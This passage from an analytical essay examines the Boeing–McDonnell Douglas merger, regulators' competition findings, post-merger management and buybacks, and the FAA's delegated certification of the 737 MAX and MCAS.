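Evidence from more than forty airlines persuaded the FTC majority that McDonnell Douglas was no longer "a meaningful competitive force" and that no plausible strategy, under any owner, would make it one again. The airlines were almost unanimous that Douglas Aircraft, the company's airliner division, no longer influenced the market, and most would not consider buying its aircraft. For decades the company had invested far less than its rivals in new models, factories and research. Its aircraft did not share cockpit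 designs or engine types, so they did not offer airlines the savings of a common fleet, as the 737 and A320 families did.

The FTC majority denied press suggestions that it might approve the merger to give the United States a national champion. It said it had no power to allow an anticompetitive merger on the grounds that it might help American trade, and called the national-champion argument "almost certainly a delusion". It also quoted a 1945 opinion by Judge Learned Hand on the common belief that immunity from competition is "a narcotic". The officials who let Boeing buy its last domestic rival therefore accepted the principle behind Lina Khan's later criticism, but differed from her on whether McDonnell Douglas still provided any competition worth protecting.

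Mary Azcuenaga, the fifth FTC commissioner, disagreed with the majority and called the airliner side of the deal a "classic case for challenge" in a separate statement. Douglas still bid for orders. It had won 4 percent of the industry's orders in 1996 and ended that year with a backlog of $7 billion, only slightly less than a year earlier. Azcuenaga also worried that approving a purchase because the target had let its products become outdated would give managers who want to sell their company a reason to let that happen. The majority replied that there was "absolutely no evidence" McDonnell Douglas had done this. Azcuenaga was less confident about what the FTC could do to fix the problem, and accepted that reasonable people might disagree about it.

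### What airlines told the European Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30 July 1997* (1997) gives Azcuenaga some support. The Commission heard from 31 airlines that had bought new large aircraft in the previous five years. Two had bought only from McDonnell Douglas. Of the other 29, 20 said McDonnell Douglas had competed for orders they gave to Boeing or Airbus, and 13 of those 20 said its involvement had affected the price or terms they got. Seven called that influence significant, two major and three minor. McDonnell Douglas had therefore helped nearly half of these airlines get a better deal, even though its share of the market was very small.

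The consultancy Lexecon, working for Airbus, studied 52 contests for orders between 1994 and 1996. It found that the price Airbus received, relative to its list price, was over 7 percent lower when McDonnell Douglas took part. Airbus had an interest in the outcome of the case, and the Commission did not explain how Lexecon had allowed for other differences between the contests, such as the size of the order. The figure also covers only orders that Airbus won.

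The Commission cited a sale of 737s to Scandinavian Airlines as a sign of Boeing's power to undercut a weaker rival. In March 1995 an evaluation committee at the airline recommended buying 50 MD-95s, a 100-seat jet that McDonnell Douglas was proposing to build, for $20 million each. According to a Washington Post report, the airline instead bought 35 new 737s at about $19 million each. Boeing's lowest published price for a 737 of that size was $32 million, and the Commission estimated that Boeing made no profit on the sale. But the case also shows how much an airline could gain from having McDonnell Douglas compete for its order.

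By the summer of 1997, however, the Commission agreed with the FTC that McDonnell Douglas was "no longer a real force" on its own. Its share of the backlog had fallen from around 19 percent in 1988 to around 6 percent in 1996. It had won almost no firm orders since October 1996, when it cancelled plans for a new wide-body (twin-aisle) aircraft. Most of the division's profit came from spare parts and support. Apart from Boeing, no one wanted to buy it, including Airbus.

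The regulators' findings can be reconciled, because the Commission's survey asked about past orders, while the FTC majority focused mainly on future ones. McDonnell Douglas could have still been pushing prices down in 1995 and had no prospects two years later.

Boeing was responsible for some of that collapse. Over nine months McDonnell Douglas lost its four largest airline customers, and three of them signed exclusive contracts with Boeing. Two of the three signed after the companies announced the merger, and Azcuenaga noted that airlines would naturally hesitate to order from McDonnell Douglas at that point. Still, McDonnell Douglas had been losing ground for eight years, and every airliner it sold was a derivative of an older Douglas design. Without the merger, it would probably have remained a weak bidder for a few more years, and airlines could have used its bids to win discounts. It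 is much less likely that it could have offered a competitor to the A320neo in 2011.

### The concentration index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the firms' percentage shares. It runs from near 0, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The European Commission measured shares by the value of the backlog, because a 747 cost about four times as much as a 737. At the end of 1996 Boeing had 64 percent, Airbus 30 and McDonnell Douglas 6, a split that Australian Competition Law's *Boeing / McDonnell Douglas* also gives. The index was therefore:

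64² + 30² + 6² = 4,096 + 900 + 36 = 5,032

After the merger, with Boeing at 70 percent, it was:

70² + 30² = 4,900 + 900 = 5,800

The consumer advocate Ralph Nader made the same kind of calculation in *Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger*, before the FTC's decision. He assumed that the three companies had 60, 35 and 5 percent of new orders, and got an increase from 4,850 to 5,450. Under the American merger guidelines of the time, any market above 1,800 was highly concentrated, and regulators presumed that an increase of more than 100 in such a market was harmful. The merger was far over both thresholds by either calculation.

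A duopoly, or market with two sellers, scores 5,000 if the two have equal shares. The 1996 market had three manufacturers but was already slightly more concentrated than that because Boeing was so large. Boeing's share alone contributed 4,096 points, and McDonnell Douglas's only 36.

The merger increased concentration more in single-aisle aircraft, the part of the market in which the 737 competes. Boeing had 55 percent of the single-aisle backlog and McDonnell Douglas had 11 percent. If Airbus had the remaining 34 percent, the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index from 4,302 to 5,512.

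### Airbus since the merger

Airbus's share hardly changed between 1989 and 1996, but the company later overtook Boeing. By May 2024 it had led in both orders and deliveries for five years in a row, according to Fortune (2024). In 2025 it delivered 793 aircraft to Boeing's 600, although Boeing won more net orders, 1,173 to 889, according to Air Data News. At the end of March 2026 Airbus (2026) had a backlog of 9,037 aircraft and Boeing (2026) reported just over 6,100, a split of about 60 to 40.

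| Share of backlog, percent | Boeing | Airbus | McDonnell Douglas | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large airliners, end of 1996 | 64 | 30 | 6 | 5,032 |
| The same, with the merger | 70 | 30 | – | 5,800 |
| Single-aisle only, end of 1996 | 55 | 34 | 11 | 4,302 |
| The same, with the merger | 66 | 34 | – | 5,512 |
| Two equal firms | 50 | 50 | – | 5,000 |
| All airliners, March 2026 | 40 | 60 | – | 5,200 |

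The 2026 shares are by number of aircraft, while the 1996 shares are by value. Since Airbus's lead is mainly in the cheaper single-aisle aircraft, Boeing's share by value is probably higher than 40 percent.

Airbus still led on deliveries later in 2026, but by a smaller margin. It delivered 547 aircraft in the first nine months (CAPA, *Airbus reports 547 commercial aircraft deliveries, 1174 gross orders for 9M2026*), while Boeing delivered 475 and took 618 net orders (Orient Aviation, *Boeing reports 161 deliveries for three months to September 30*, 2026). Airbus's net orders had reached 1,305 by the end of October (Orient Aviation, *Airbus reports 74 deliveries for October*, 2026).

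These figures make it hard to argue that Boeing has faced less competition since the merger than before it. But some of Airbus's recent lead resulted from the MAX crashes, and that part can't have put pressure on the people who designed the aircraft. The pressure that mattered to them came from the rush of orders for the A320neo in 2011.

### What the index leaves out

The index is a poor guide to competition in a market where a few large customers invite bids, because a bidder can lower the price of an order that it loses. McDonnell Douglas contributed only 36 points to the index, but 13 airlines said it had affected the terms they got.

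An overall index also hides differences between types of aircraft. *Dynamic Efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger* (An and Zhao, 2019) examines medium-sized wide-bodies, which seat about 300 people. In the five years after the merger, average inflation-adjusted prices in this group fell by 23.4 percent at Airbus and 18.4 percent at Boeing, even though the merger had combined McDonnell Douglas's 37.1 percent share of the 1997 market with Boeing's 22.2 percent.

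An and Zhao's explanation is that an aircraft costs less to build as its manufacturer builds more of them. Boeing soon stopped making McDonnell Douglas's MD-11, which left more sales for its own 777 and so gave Boeing more practice building it. In their simulations, customers gained between $0.11 billion and $5.14 billion, depending on how much of the experience from the MD-11 carried over to the 777. Without this learning effect, the model predicted a loss of $0.92 billion. The prices are an appraiser's estimates of what each aircraft model was worth, which may differ from what airlines paid.

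Prices of single-aisle aircraft rose by 5.6 percent over the same five years. One would expect prices to rise after the market lost a bidder that used to push them down, but An and Zhao did not test whether the merger caused this increase.

Market shares are also a poor guide to whether an airline can switch manufacturers. In 1997 Boeing had built about 60 percent of the large Western passenger jets in service, McDonnell Douglas 24 percent and Airbus 14. The airlines that replied to the Commission all said that their existing fleet mattered when they chose new aircraft, and the Commission thought this could outweigh a competitor's lower price. Adding McDonnell Douglas's share to Boeing's overstates how much the merger increased Boeing's advantage, because an airline flying McDonnell Douglas jets would have had to retrain its pilots whether it moved to Boeing or to Airbus.

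Capacity has become a bigger obstacle. When the US government was limiting 737 production in 2024 because of safety problems, Airbus could take little advantage. Fortune reported that Airbus was already building aircraft as fast as it could and had more than 8,600 on order. By late 2025, each manufacturer had about 11 years of orders at current production rates, according to Travel Extra's *Boeing takes lead of 116 to 75 over Airbus in November orders*. Reuters' *Airbus, Boeing need busy December to hit 2026 jet delivery targets* (2026) reported that Airbus needed to deliver a record 160 aircraft in December 2026 to meet its target for the year.

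An airline that loses confidence in Boeing therefore has to join a long queue at Airbus. That queue is the best evidence for a limited version of the lost-competition explanation. Two manufacturers can compete fiercely for orders while customers who have already ordered, or who need aircraft soon, have little power over either. A healthy third manufacturer might have given those customers another option.

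The index also doesn't measure how well managers use what a company owns. *Dynamic Capabilities Analysis and Merger Control* uses Boeing's poor performance after the merger to discuss how regulators could assess managers' ability to innovate. Neither the FTC majority nor the Commission tried to predict who would run Boeing after the merger.

### The 20-year contracts

Boeing's exclusive contracts with three US airlines arguably threatened competition more than its purchase of McDonnell Douglas did. In November 1996 American Airlines agreed to buy jets only from Boeing until 2018. It ordered 103 aircraft, including 75 737s, and received rights to buy another 527 at protected prices with as little as 15 months' notice. American reportedly gave only its promise of exclusivity in return for these rights. Delta signed a 20-year agreement in March 1997, with 106 firm orders, and Continental agreed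 in principle to similar terms that June. According to the European Commission, no manufacturer of large airliners had made such a deal before.

The Commission estimated that about 12,000 aircraft not yet on order would be delivered worldwide by 2016, and that the three contracts covered 13 percent of them. In the United States, the contracts covered more than 30 percent of such deliveries. The Commission feared that other big airlines would want the same benefits. If the ten largest all signed similar contracts, Airbus would lose access to over 40 percent of the world market. Airbus could not respond with exclusive deals of its own because it did not make aircraft in every size.

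The FTC estimated that Boeing's exclusive contracts with American, Delta and Continental covered about 11 percent of the worldwide market. The majority found the contracts "potentially troubling" and promised to monitor them, but took no action. Commissioner Azcuenaga thought 11 percent was too small to be a concern and saw no connection between the contracts and the merger. The European Commission did see a connection, because the three airlines had the first, third and fourth largest fleets of McDonnell Douglas aircraft. After the merger, Boeing could offer to support those older jets and cancel the airlines' outstanding McDonnell Douglas orders without penalty.

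To get the merger approved in Europe, Boeing promised not to enforce its exclusive rights under the three contracts. It also promised to sign no new exclusive contracts until 1 August 2007, unless another manufacturer had offered one first.

As worded, these promises left American free to buy from Airbus in 2011. The original agreement had seven years left to run, but Boeing had promised the Commission not to hold American to it, and that promise, unlike the ban on new contracts, had no end date. American had stayed with Boeing until then anyway, probably because of its protected prices and the convenience of a common fleet.

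The review of the merger added to the competitive pressure that produced the MAX, which complicates the case against the merger. Boeing gave up its exclusive rights under the contracts because it needed the Commission's approval to buy McDonnell Douglas. Without the merger, American might still have had a binding contract with Boeing in 2011, unless a regulator had challenged it separately. That would have made it much harder for American to threaten to leave. Boeing would still have had to worry about other airlines ordering the A320neo, but it might have felt able to take longer and design a new aircraft.

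### Bombardier and COMAC

In 1997 the European Commission expected no new manufacturer to affect competition in the foreseeable future. Boeing had estimated that developing a new wide-body would cost more than $10 billion. Two companies have since entered the single-aisle market.

Bombardier, a Canadian company, developed the C Series for 100 to 150 passengers. The smaller C Series was the size of the MD-95, which Boeing had inherited in the merger, renamed the 717 and stopped making in 2006. Delta ordered 75 C Series jets in 2016. In April 2017 Boeing complained to the US government that Bombardier had used subsidies to sell them below cost. The Commerce Department decided on duties of almost 300 percent, but in January 2018 the US International Trade Commission ruled unanimously that Boeing had suffered no injury, so the duties never took effect. By then Bombardier had agreed to give Airbus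 control of the programme, and Airbus now sells the aircraft as the A220.

In its complaint, Boeing asked Washington for protection from a new competitor, but the outcome shows that it could not count on getting it. The complaint also helped push Bombardier to give Airbus control of the competing aircraft. Boeing filed it the month after the FAA certified the first MAX, too late to affect the MAX's design.

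COMAC, a Chinese state-owned manufacturer, makes the C919, which is about the same size as the 737 and the A320. ITIF estimates COMAC's subsidies at $75 billion. The C919 entered airline service in China in May 2023. In April 2025 the head of the EU's aviation safety agency said European approval would take another three to six years. COMAC may eventually become the third manufacturer that airlines have lacked since 1997, but it offered them no alternative when they were ordering the MAX.

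### Khan and her critics

Khan used Boeing as an example when she objected to the idea that the United States should shield its large technology companies from competition law to help them compete with foreign rivals. The law firm Mintz (2024) noted that the event where she spoke focused heavily on AI.

Part of her case was that American policymakers had wanted a national champion and the merger gave them one. ITIF answers that the FTC explicitly rejected this reasoning and that the merger was about defence. In 1993 the Defense Department told its contractors to cut their overheads, which led to a wave of mergers. McDonnell Douglas then lost its chance to build the next generation of fighter aircraft, and Boeing was a natural buyer because the two companies' military businesses hardly overlapped.

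The European Commission's decision supports ITIF's view that defence was important. On 13 July 1997 the Defense and Justice Departments told the Commission that blocking the merger could harm American defence interests. The House of Representatives had voted 416 to 2 to warn the Europeans against interfering. But this lobbying also supports Khan's argument. A government that lobbies a foreign regulator for a company because it depends on that company for weapons is treating it much like a national champion, even if the FTC's commissioners were thinking only about airliners.

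ITIF also understates the merger's commercial effect. It calls McDonnell Douglas "failing", a description the FTC majority expressly declined to adopt, and says the effect on the airliner market was minimal. That second claim fits McDonnell Douglas's prospects in 1997 but not the discounts it had been winning for airlines a year or two earlier.

ITIF argues more convincingly that blocking the merger would not have kept three strong manufacturers in business. It describes large airliners as a "natural duopoly" because development is so expensive, and experience cuts costs so much, that the world market has rarely supported more than two producers. It also points out that competition had helped to ruin McDonnell Douglas. From the 1960s, the company competed with Lockheed for the same part of the wide-body market with similar aircraft. Neither aircraft made money, Lockheed gave up airliners,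 and McDonnell Douglas cut back on new products. But the number of manufacturers also depended on government support. By ITIF's own account, Airbus would probably not have broken into the market without large subsidies, so a government willing to pay might have kept a third company going.

Khan claims that firms with little competition have little incentive to improve their products. That does not fit Boeing's hurried response to the A320neo, but it is a better fit for what happened after airlines had ordered the MAX and could no longer easily switch to another plane.

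A third manufacturer might have made Boeing more careful by giving those airlines another option, or it might have made Boeing hurry even more. The evidence regulators gathered doesn't show which, because they asked airlines how McDonnell Douglas had affected prices and terms, not safety.

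## How management changed after the merger

### Who ran the combined company

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, and Boeing's chief executive, Phil Condit, kept his job. Harry Stonecipher, who had run McDonnell Douglas, became president and chief operating officer and was soon more visible than Condit. The exchange of shares made Stonecipher and John McDonnell, of McDonnell Douglas's founding family, Boeing's largest individual shareholders, according to *The 737 MAX Tragedy* (2022), a blogger's summary of Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind*. *Boeing VS. Boeing* (2000), Jerry Useem's article for Fortune, reported that people in Seattle were joking that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. That year another McDonnell Douglas veteran, Mike Sears, became chief financial officer with no direct experience of finance.

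Many of the new managers and methods came from outside McDonnell Douglas. Stonecipher had spent only about three years there, after 26 at General Electric (GE). Debby Hopkins, who rebuilt Boeing's finance department before Sears took over, came from General Motors. Dumez (2022) points out in *Comment Boeing est parti en vrille* that Jim McNerney, the chief executive who launched the MAX, had trained at GE under Jack Welch, then the most admired manager in America. Dennis Muilenburg, who was in charge when the two aircraft crashed, had joined Boeing as a college intern. If managers from McDonnell Douglas shaped the MAX, they did so mostly through habits that remained at Boeing after they left.

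### What Stonecipher set out to change

Condit resigned in December 2003 after a series of incidents over business conduct, which Boeing's chairman, Lewis Platt, described to Knowledge at Wharton. Stonecipher came out of retirement to replace him. In February 2004, Stonecipher told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change Boeing's culture so that it would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He added, as quoted by the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, that Boeing was a great engineering firm but people invest in a company to make money.

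Executives rarely confirm their critics' account so plainly. The remark is good evidence of what Stonecipher wanted but weaker evidence of what he achieved, and he was talking about profit rather than safety.

Useem reports that Boeing's finance staff had been so secretive that even line managers did not know what things cost. Stonecipher once asked at the Renton factory how much money was tied up in a fuselage, and nobody could answer. Hopkins taught managers to calculate the return on the assets they used, and produced charts showing which programmes created value and which destroyed it. Boeing also sent managers to a leadership centre outside St. Louis that Stonecipher had modelled on GE's. Condit sometimes played a Wall Street analyst there and harshly criticised the trainees' imaginary earnings.

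Robison sees this as a loss. In a passage reproduced in Goodreads' *Flying Blind Quotes*, he writes that the old Boeing kept cost data from ordinary engineers so that it would not compromise their designs. At a 2022 conference, he said that one engineer had been told in an evaluation that ideas were measured in dollars, and that another had targets tied to reducing costs (Haupt, 2022, *Lessons of Boeing's Cultural Decline*).

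Engineers can know what parts cost and still do good work. The danger comes when managers reward people for saving money but not for finding problems. Robison's two examples suggest that Boeing's managers did this, but neither engineer is known to have worked on MCAS.

### Chicago and the suppliers

Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. In *Rescue Mission* (2020), written for the American Economic Liberties Project, Maureen Tkacik argues that this move and later reorganisations undermined a habit of frank meetings. Alan Mulally, who ran the airliner division from 1998, had rewarded managers for being open about their worries. Tkacik adds that under McNerney, Boeing moved staff who worked on customer relations and simulator training to California and Florida.

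Moving Boeing's headquarters to Chicago put distance between top executives and engineers, but the airliner division stayed near Seattle. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, worked in that division, so the distance to Chicago cannot explain why he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor. Scattering the training staff might have mattered more, because Boeing's pilots and engineers had to agree on what airlines needed to know about MCAS.

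Boeing also gave more work to suppliers, which on the 787 eventually included research and some of the investment (Northwest Labor Press, 2011). Outsourcing is less relevant to the crashes, because Boeing's own employees decided how to classify MCAS and describe it to the FAA.

### The engineers

After the merger Boeing adopted the slogan "Less family, more team" and stopped automatically extending one union's gains to the others. In February 2000 its engineers began a 40-day strike, the first major one in their union's 56 years, and delayed at least 50 aircraft. In an internal survey that year, 39 percent of employees rated Boeing favourably as a place to work compared with other companies, down from 61 percent two years earlier. Employees in Seattle were leaving at twice the normal rate.

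The strikers wanted respect, better benefits and more exciting work. Above all, they wanted to build a new aircraft, and they feared Boeing had become too cautious to try. Useem does not report that any of them said Boeing's existing aircraft had become less safe. The caution they feared fits the later decision to re-engine the 737 better than it fits the mistakes in MCAS.

Stonecipher's record complicates even the complaint about new aircraft. The Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec* reported that when he returned in 2003, Barbara Beyer, an aviation consultant, worried that he cared more about immediate profits than about Boeing's long-term opportunities. In April 2004 he launched the all-new 7E7, which became the 787. He ranked the launch high among his achievements in an interview for FlightGlobal's *Boeing chief executive Harry Stonecipher believes the USgiant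 has proved its mix*.

Tkacik suggests a more direct connection to MCAS. She writes that Boeing used to keep very senior engineers as go-betweens among its projects and top managers, and later pushed many of them out. She believes these engineers would have prevented the MAX disaster. This is plausible, because several people at Boeing each knew part of what was wrong with MCAS and nobody put the parts together. Establishing it would require evidence that such engineers had left the 737 programme and that they used to catch mistakes of this kind.

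### How good the testimony is

Robison spent hundreds of hours interviewing Boeing engineers. He had also covered the company since 1998, so he did not depend entirely on what people remembered after the crashes. In an extract from *Flying Blind* published by WTTW, he writes that a federal mediator in the 2000 strike privately described the merger as "hunter killer assassins" meeting Boy Scouts. In Haupt's account of a talk by Robison, the phrase seems to come from an engineer who spoke to the mediator. The discrepancy is small, but it matters because the line is often repeated and an engineer on strike is a less neutral witness than a mediator. Dumez, a management scholar, calls the book's investigation remarkable but says its analysis is not always rigorous, which he thinks partly weakens its conclusions.

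The House committee's witnesses provide weaker evidence on changes in management than on MCAS. Several current and former employees told the committee's staff that schedules and costs had gradually taken priority over engineering and safety. These employees had contacted the committee themselves after the crashes, and the staff don't name them or say how many there were. The staff cite press reports for the claim that the merger changed Boeing's priorities.

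Useem's article is valuable because he wrote it 18 years before the Lion Air crash, so its view of the merger is not hindsight. An insider was already calling the conflict "the Boy Scouts vs. the mercenaries". But Useem was reporting months after a bitter strike, and the people who disliked Stonecipher most were union officials.

The best-designed evidence comes from four researchers who followed Boeing's workforce from 1996, before the merger, to 2006. *Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010) is an extract from their book, *Turbulence*. They drew on hundreds of interviews and on data from thousands of employees, according to the University of Puget Sound. They documented more outsourcing, layoffs and shifts in management style, according to KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company* (2015). Because they studied only one company,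 they could not separate the merger's effects from those of everything else that happened in those years. The research for *Turbulence* also ended five years before Boeing launched the MAX, although two of the researchers continued the study and published a second book in 2015.

McMillan's academic case study, *The Transformation of Boeing from Technological Leadership to Financial Engineering and Decline*, adds less than its title suggests. It opens with the business author Jim Collins's 2000 remark to Useem about Boeing being "an engineering-driven company", and it quotes Robison on buybacks. Agreement among several works is weak evidence when they rely on the same few witnesses.

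Boeing's current managers accept that its culture needs to improve. In *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026), Boeing's account of an employee survey, chief executive Kelly Ortberg spoke of getting "back to a company we can all be proud of". Airways reported that in an earlier survey, only 42 percent of employees had confidence in senior leaders, and some found it hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. Neither survey shows when these problems began.

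### Buybacks and dividends

Critics most often quote figures from William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç, two economists who wrote about Boeing for The American Prospect in 2019. From the beginning of 2013 to March 2019, Boeing spent $43.1 billion, or 104 percent of its profits, buying back its own shares, which tends to raise the price of the remaining ones. It paid another $17.4 billion, or 42 percent of its profits, in dividends. Boeing could pay out more than it earned partly because airlines put down deposits on aircraft years before delivery.

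The House committee's staff repeat these totals and cite Lazonick's argument that the payments may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. The staff say Boeing spent the money during the design, development and certification of the MAX, but the yearly figures show that this is only about half true.

| Year | Buybacks, $ billion | The 737 MAX in that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0 | Boeing cuts test hours; a pilot takes over ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure |
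| 2013 | 2.8 | Employees agree to present MCAS as part of an older system |
| 2014 | 6.0 | Boeing announces that pilots will not need a simulator course |
| 2015 | 6.8 | An employee asks whether one failed sensor could mislead MCAS |
| 2016 | 7.0 | Boeing expands MCAS without repeating its failure analysis |
| 2017 | 9.2 | The FAA certifies the MAX |
| 2018 | 9.0 | Lion Air flight 610 crashes |
| 2019, to March | 2.3 | Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashes |

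Boeing spent $20.5 billion of the $43.1 billion in 2017 or later, mostly after certification. That money could have paid for correcting MCAS faster, but not for a better original design.

The committee's clearest example of a cut in testing came before Boeing resumed buybacks. In July 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the MAX's avionics regression testing, in which engineers check that a change to the electronics has not broken something else. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. It is not clear that any of these hours would have gone to MCAS. Even at a high estimate of $500 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $6.5 million, less than Boeing spent on buybacks on an average day in 2013.

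A shortage of cash therefore cannot explain the cut or the other omissions. Analysing what happens when a sensor fails, or testing a few more pilots in a simulator, would have cost very little by Boeing's standards. Managers probably had to meet cost targets however much money the company had. For example, Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the MAX from having to include a modern system that ranks warnings for the crew, partly because it would have been expensive to install.

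Lazonick and Sakinç's own article focuses on a choice that did require billions, developing a new aircraft. They note that Boeing's average yearly spending on buybacks since 2013 was about equal to the extra $7 billion that the aircraft would have cost, and they leave for further investigation whether executives sacrificed it to the share price. Boeing bought back no shares in 2011, when it chose to re-engine the 737, and its main worry then was time. Their criticism applies better to 2004 to 2008, when Boeing spent $11.0 billion on buybacks and could have begun replacing the 737 before Airbus announced the A320neo. But Boeing was already developing the 787 and may not have had enough engineers for two new aircraft.

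Executives' pay gave them reason to care about financial results and shareholders' returns. Lazonick and Sakinç calculate that Muilenburg received $95.9 million from 2015 to 2018, 51 percent of it from shares and options and 34 percent from bonuses based on financial results. From 2014 Boeing linked much of its top executives' long-term pay to how its shareholders' returns compared with those at 24 other companies. Teal, who approved MCAS, received stock for getting the MAX into the air. In December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, the board raised the dividend by 20 percent and authorised $20 billion of new buybacks.

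### Boeing before the merger

The old Boeing, which the engineers missed, was badly run in some ways. According to Useem, it tracked aircraft parts with a manual numbering system from the Second World War. Changing one part of a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings, and workers sometimes fetched missing parts by bicycle. Attempts at automation had left the company with 450 computer systems, few of which could exchange data. Boeing began to replace these systems in 1994, three years before it bought McDonnell Douglas.

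In the middle of that work, Boeing started a price war. Ron Woodard, who ran the airliner division, wanted 67 percent of the market and discounted heavily to take orders from Airbus. He apparently believed forecasts that the new production system would cut costs by a quarter before he had to deliver the aircraft. Boeing won so many orders that it tried to double its output while changing how it built its aircraft. In October 1997 it had to stop the 737 and 747 production lines for 25 days, and it reported a loss of $178 million for the year. The breakdown cost about $3 billion in all, according to The Seattle Times' *New bottom line is retirement* (2002).

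The merger had closed only in August, too late to have caused this. Woodard came from Boeing, and he took the risk to beat Airbus. The episode also helps explain Stonecipher's influence. Investors were furious, Condit lost patience with his old colleagues, and in 1998 he replaced Woodard at Stonecipher's urging. Condit said he could not have managed without someone like Stonecipher. By 2000, workers needed 6,500 hours to build a new-model 737, down from as many as 30,000.

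This does not show that the old Boeing was careless about safety, since a company can lose track of its costs and still check its designs thoroughly. But Boeing's earlier managers also had to think about money, and it is misleading to compare the MAX's managers with them as if they did not.

### Shareholder value elsewhere

Boeing's managers were also following a wider trend in American business. Robison himself writes that what happened at Boeing reflects forces at work across American business since the 1980s. In 1997, the year of the merger, the Business Roundtable, which lobbies for the largest American companies, declared that a company's first duty was to its shareholders. According to McMillan, that was also the year American companies began to spend more on buying back their own shares than on dividends. Tkacik writes that companies in the S&P 500 spent about $5.3 trillion on buybacks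 in the decade to 2020.

Boeing might therefore have adopted much the same financial policies without merging with McDonnell Douglas. The trend also gives reason to doubt that such policies alone make a company unsafe. American airlines spent 96 percent of their free cash flow on buybacks over that decade, while flying became safer. However, airlines do not design aircraft, and a design weakness can stay hidden for years, while problems in a badly run flight operation may show sooner.

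### Separating the three causes

Weak competition, pressure from Airbus, and managers who came from McDonnell Douglas could each have led Boeing to cut costs and listen less to engineers. Telling these causes apart requires knowing when the changes happened, who made them, and where the money went.

If the managers from McDonnell Douglas were responsible, Boeing should have changed after they arrived, and changed more than similar companies did. Stonecipher's statement and the fall in morale are evidence that Boeing did change. But the same ideas spread through American business, which is evidence against Boeing having changed more than other companies. The case against the managers would be much stronger if someone could trace a particular decision about MCAS to a rule or a manager that came from McDonnell Douglas.

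One sign of weak competition would be managers who took their customers for granted. Dollars & Sense (2021) asserts that Boeing's near-monopoly let its executives forgo building better and safer aircraft. The timing of the buybacks gives this some support. Boeing resumed them in 2013, after taking more than 2,500 orders for the MAX, worth an estimated $140 billion, and executives who expected to lose those customers to Airbus would probably have kept more cash. An internal document showing that managers rejected a safety improvement because airlines had nowhere else to go would be far better evidence. The messages about Level B training instead show employees worried about losing customers.

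Pressure from Airbus should have made Boeing cut costs when Airbus was gaining ground and spend the savings on lower prices or better aircraft. The timing fits the 1990s well, since Airbus was growing when Boeing began its overhaul in 1994 and outsold Boeing for the first time in 1999. Woodard's discounts also fit, but Boeing's payouts after 2012 do not, because it gave shareholders almost one and a half times what it earned. A company forced to economise by a rival does not usually have that much money to pay out.

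The most likely history combines all three explanations. The contest with Airbus led to the production breakdown of 1997, which gave Stonecipher his authority. His methods suited investors and outlasted him, and a full order book later let executives pay out the proceeds to shareholders. The merger mattered mainly because it brought Stonecipher to Boeing when Condit wanted someone like him. Without it, Boeing might have hired another manager trained at GE, as it did when it chose McNerney in 2005.

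## The only American manufacturer and its regulator

Boeing could not deliver the MAX until the FAA approved it. The agency could have required MCAS to use both sensors, or pilots to train for its failure. It did neither, largely because the officials who might have objected did not know what the software could do.

### Boeing employees who acted for the FAA

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Regulators in other countries do the same, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best. According to the staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the FAA changed the arrangement in 2005. Before then, it appointed individual engineers, some employed by manufacturers and some independent, who each had a regular contact at the agency. Under the new system, it authorises a whole company, and an experienced company such as Boeing chooses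 and manages the people who do the work.

By 2019 Boeing paid and supervised about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. This created the kind of conflict of interest that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in AI companies "checking their own homework". Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of enquiries the specialists received. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told The Seattle Times that under the old one, "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to judge as the FAA would. The engineer may remember the old system too fondly, since the FAA rarely removed anyone, and one removal in the 1990s took more than three years.

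The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 42 to 45 employees. About two dozen were engineers, so each had roughly 60 representatives to watch in addition to their own certification work. Only six were senior, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators that the FAA commissioned after the crashes.

In principle, the FAA delegates routine work and keeps whatever is new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Delegating more work can be reasonable as a design settles, but Boeing was making MCAS more powerful during that period.

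### How the enlarged MCAS got through

The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving MCAS but later delegated it. When Boeing strengthened the software in March 2016, it did not update the certification plans or tell the FAA office that oversaw the company. FAA test pilots in Seattle knew about the change because it affected flights they took part in, but they did not tell other parts of the agency. One of these was the group that let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual that month. Boeing's silence was therefore only part of the reason that others at the FAA did not know.

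The authorised representatives could have alerted the FAA. In June 2016, after a Boeing test pilot had trouble trimming against repeated MCAS activations, one representative asked whether airline pilots could cope. Colleagues reviewed the question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, but nobody told the FAA. No rule obliged the representatives to report such worries, so they may have kept quiet without fearing their managers, simply because they thought their job was to check the aircraft against the regulations.

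At least one of them saw that the system was not working, and complained in a February 2016 email that Boeing's technical groups gave the FAA very different amounts of detail and that there was "no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting".

The FAA first analysed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. The international panel believed that specialists would probably have noticed that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls if they had known the details earlier. The panel was judging in hindsight, but FAA specialists did object to other features of the MAX when they knew about them.

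### The 2016 survey

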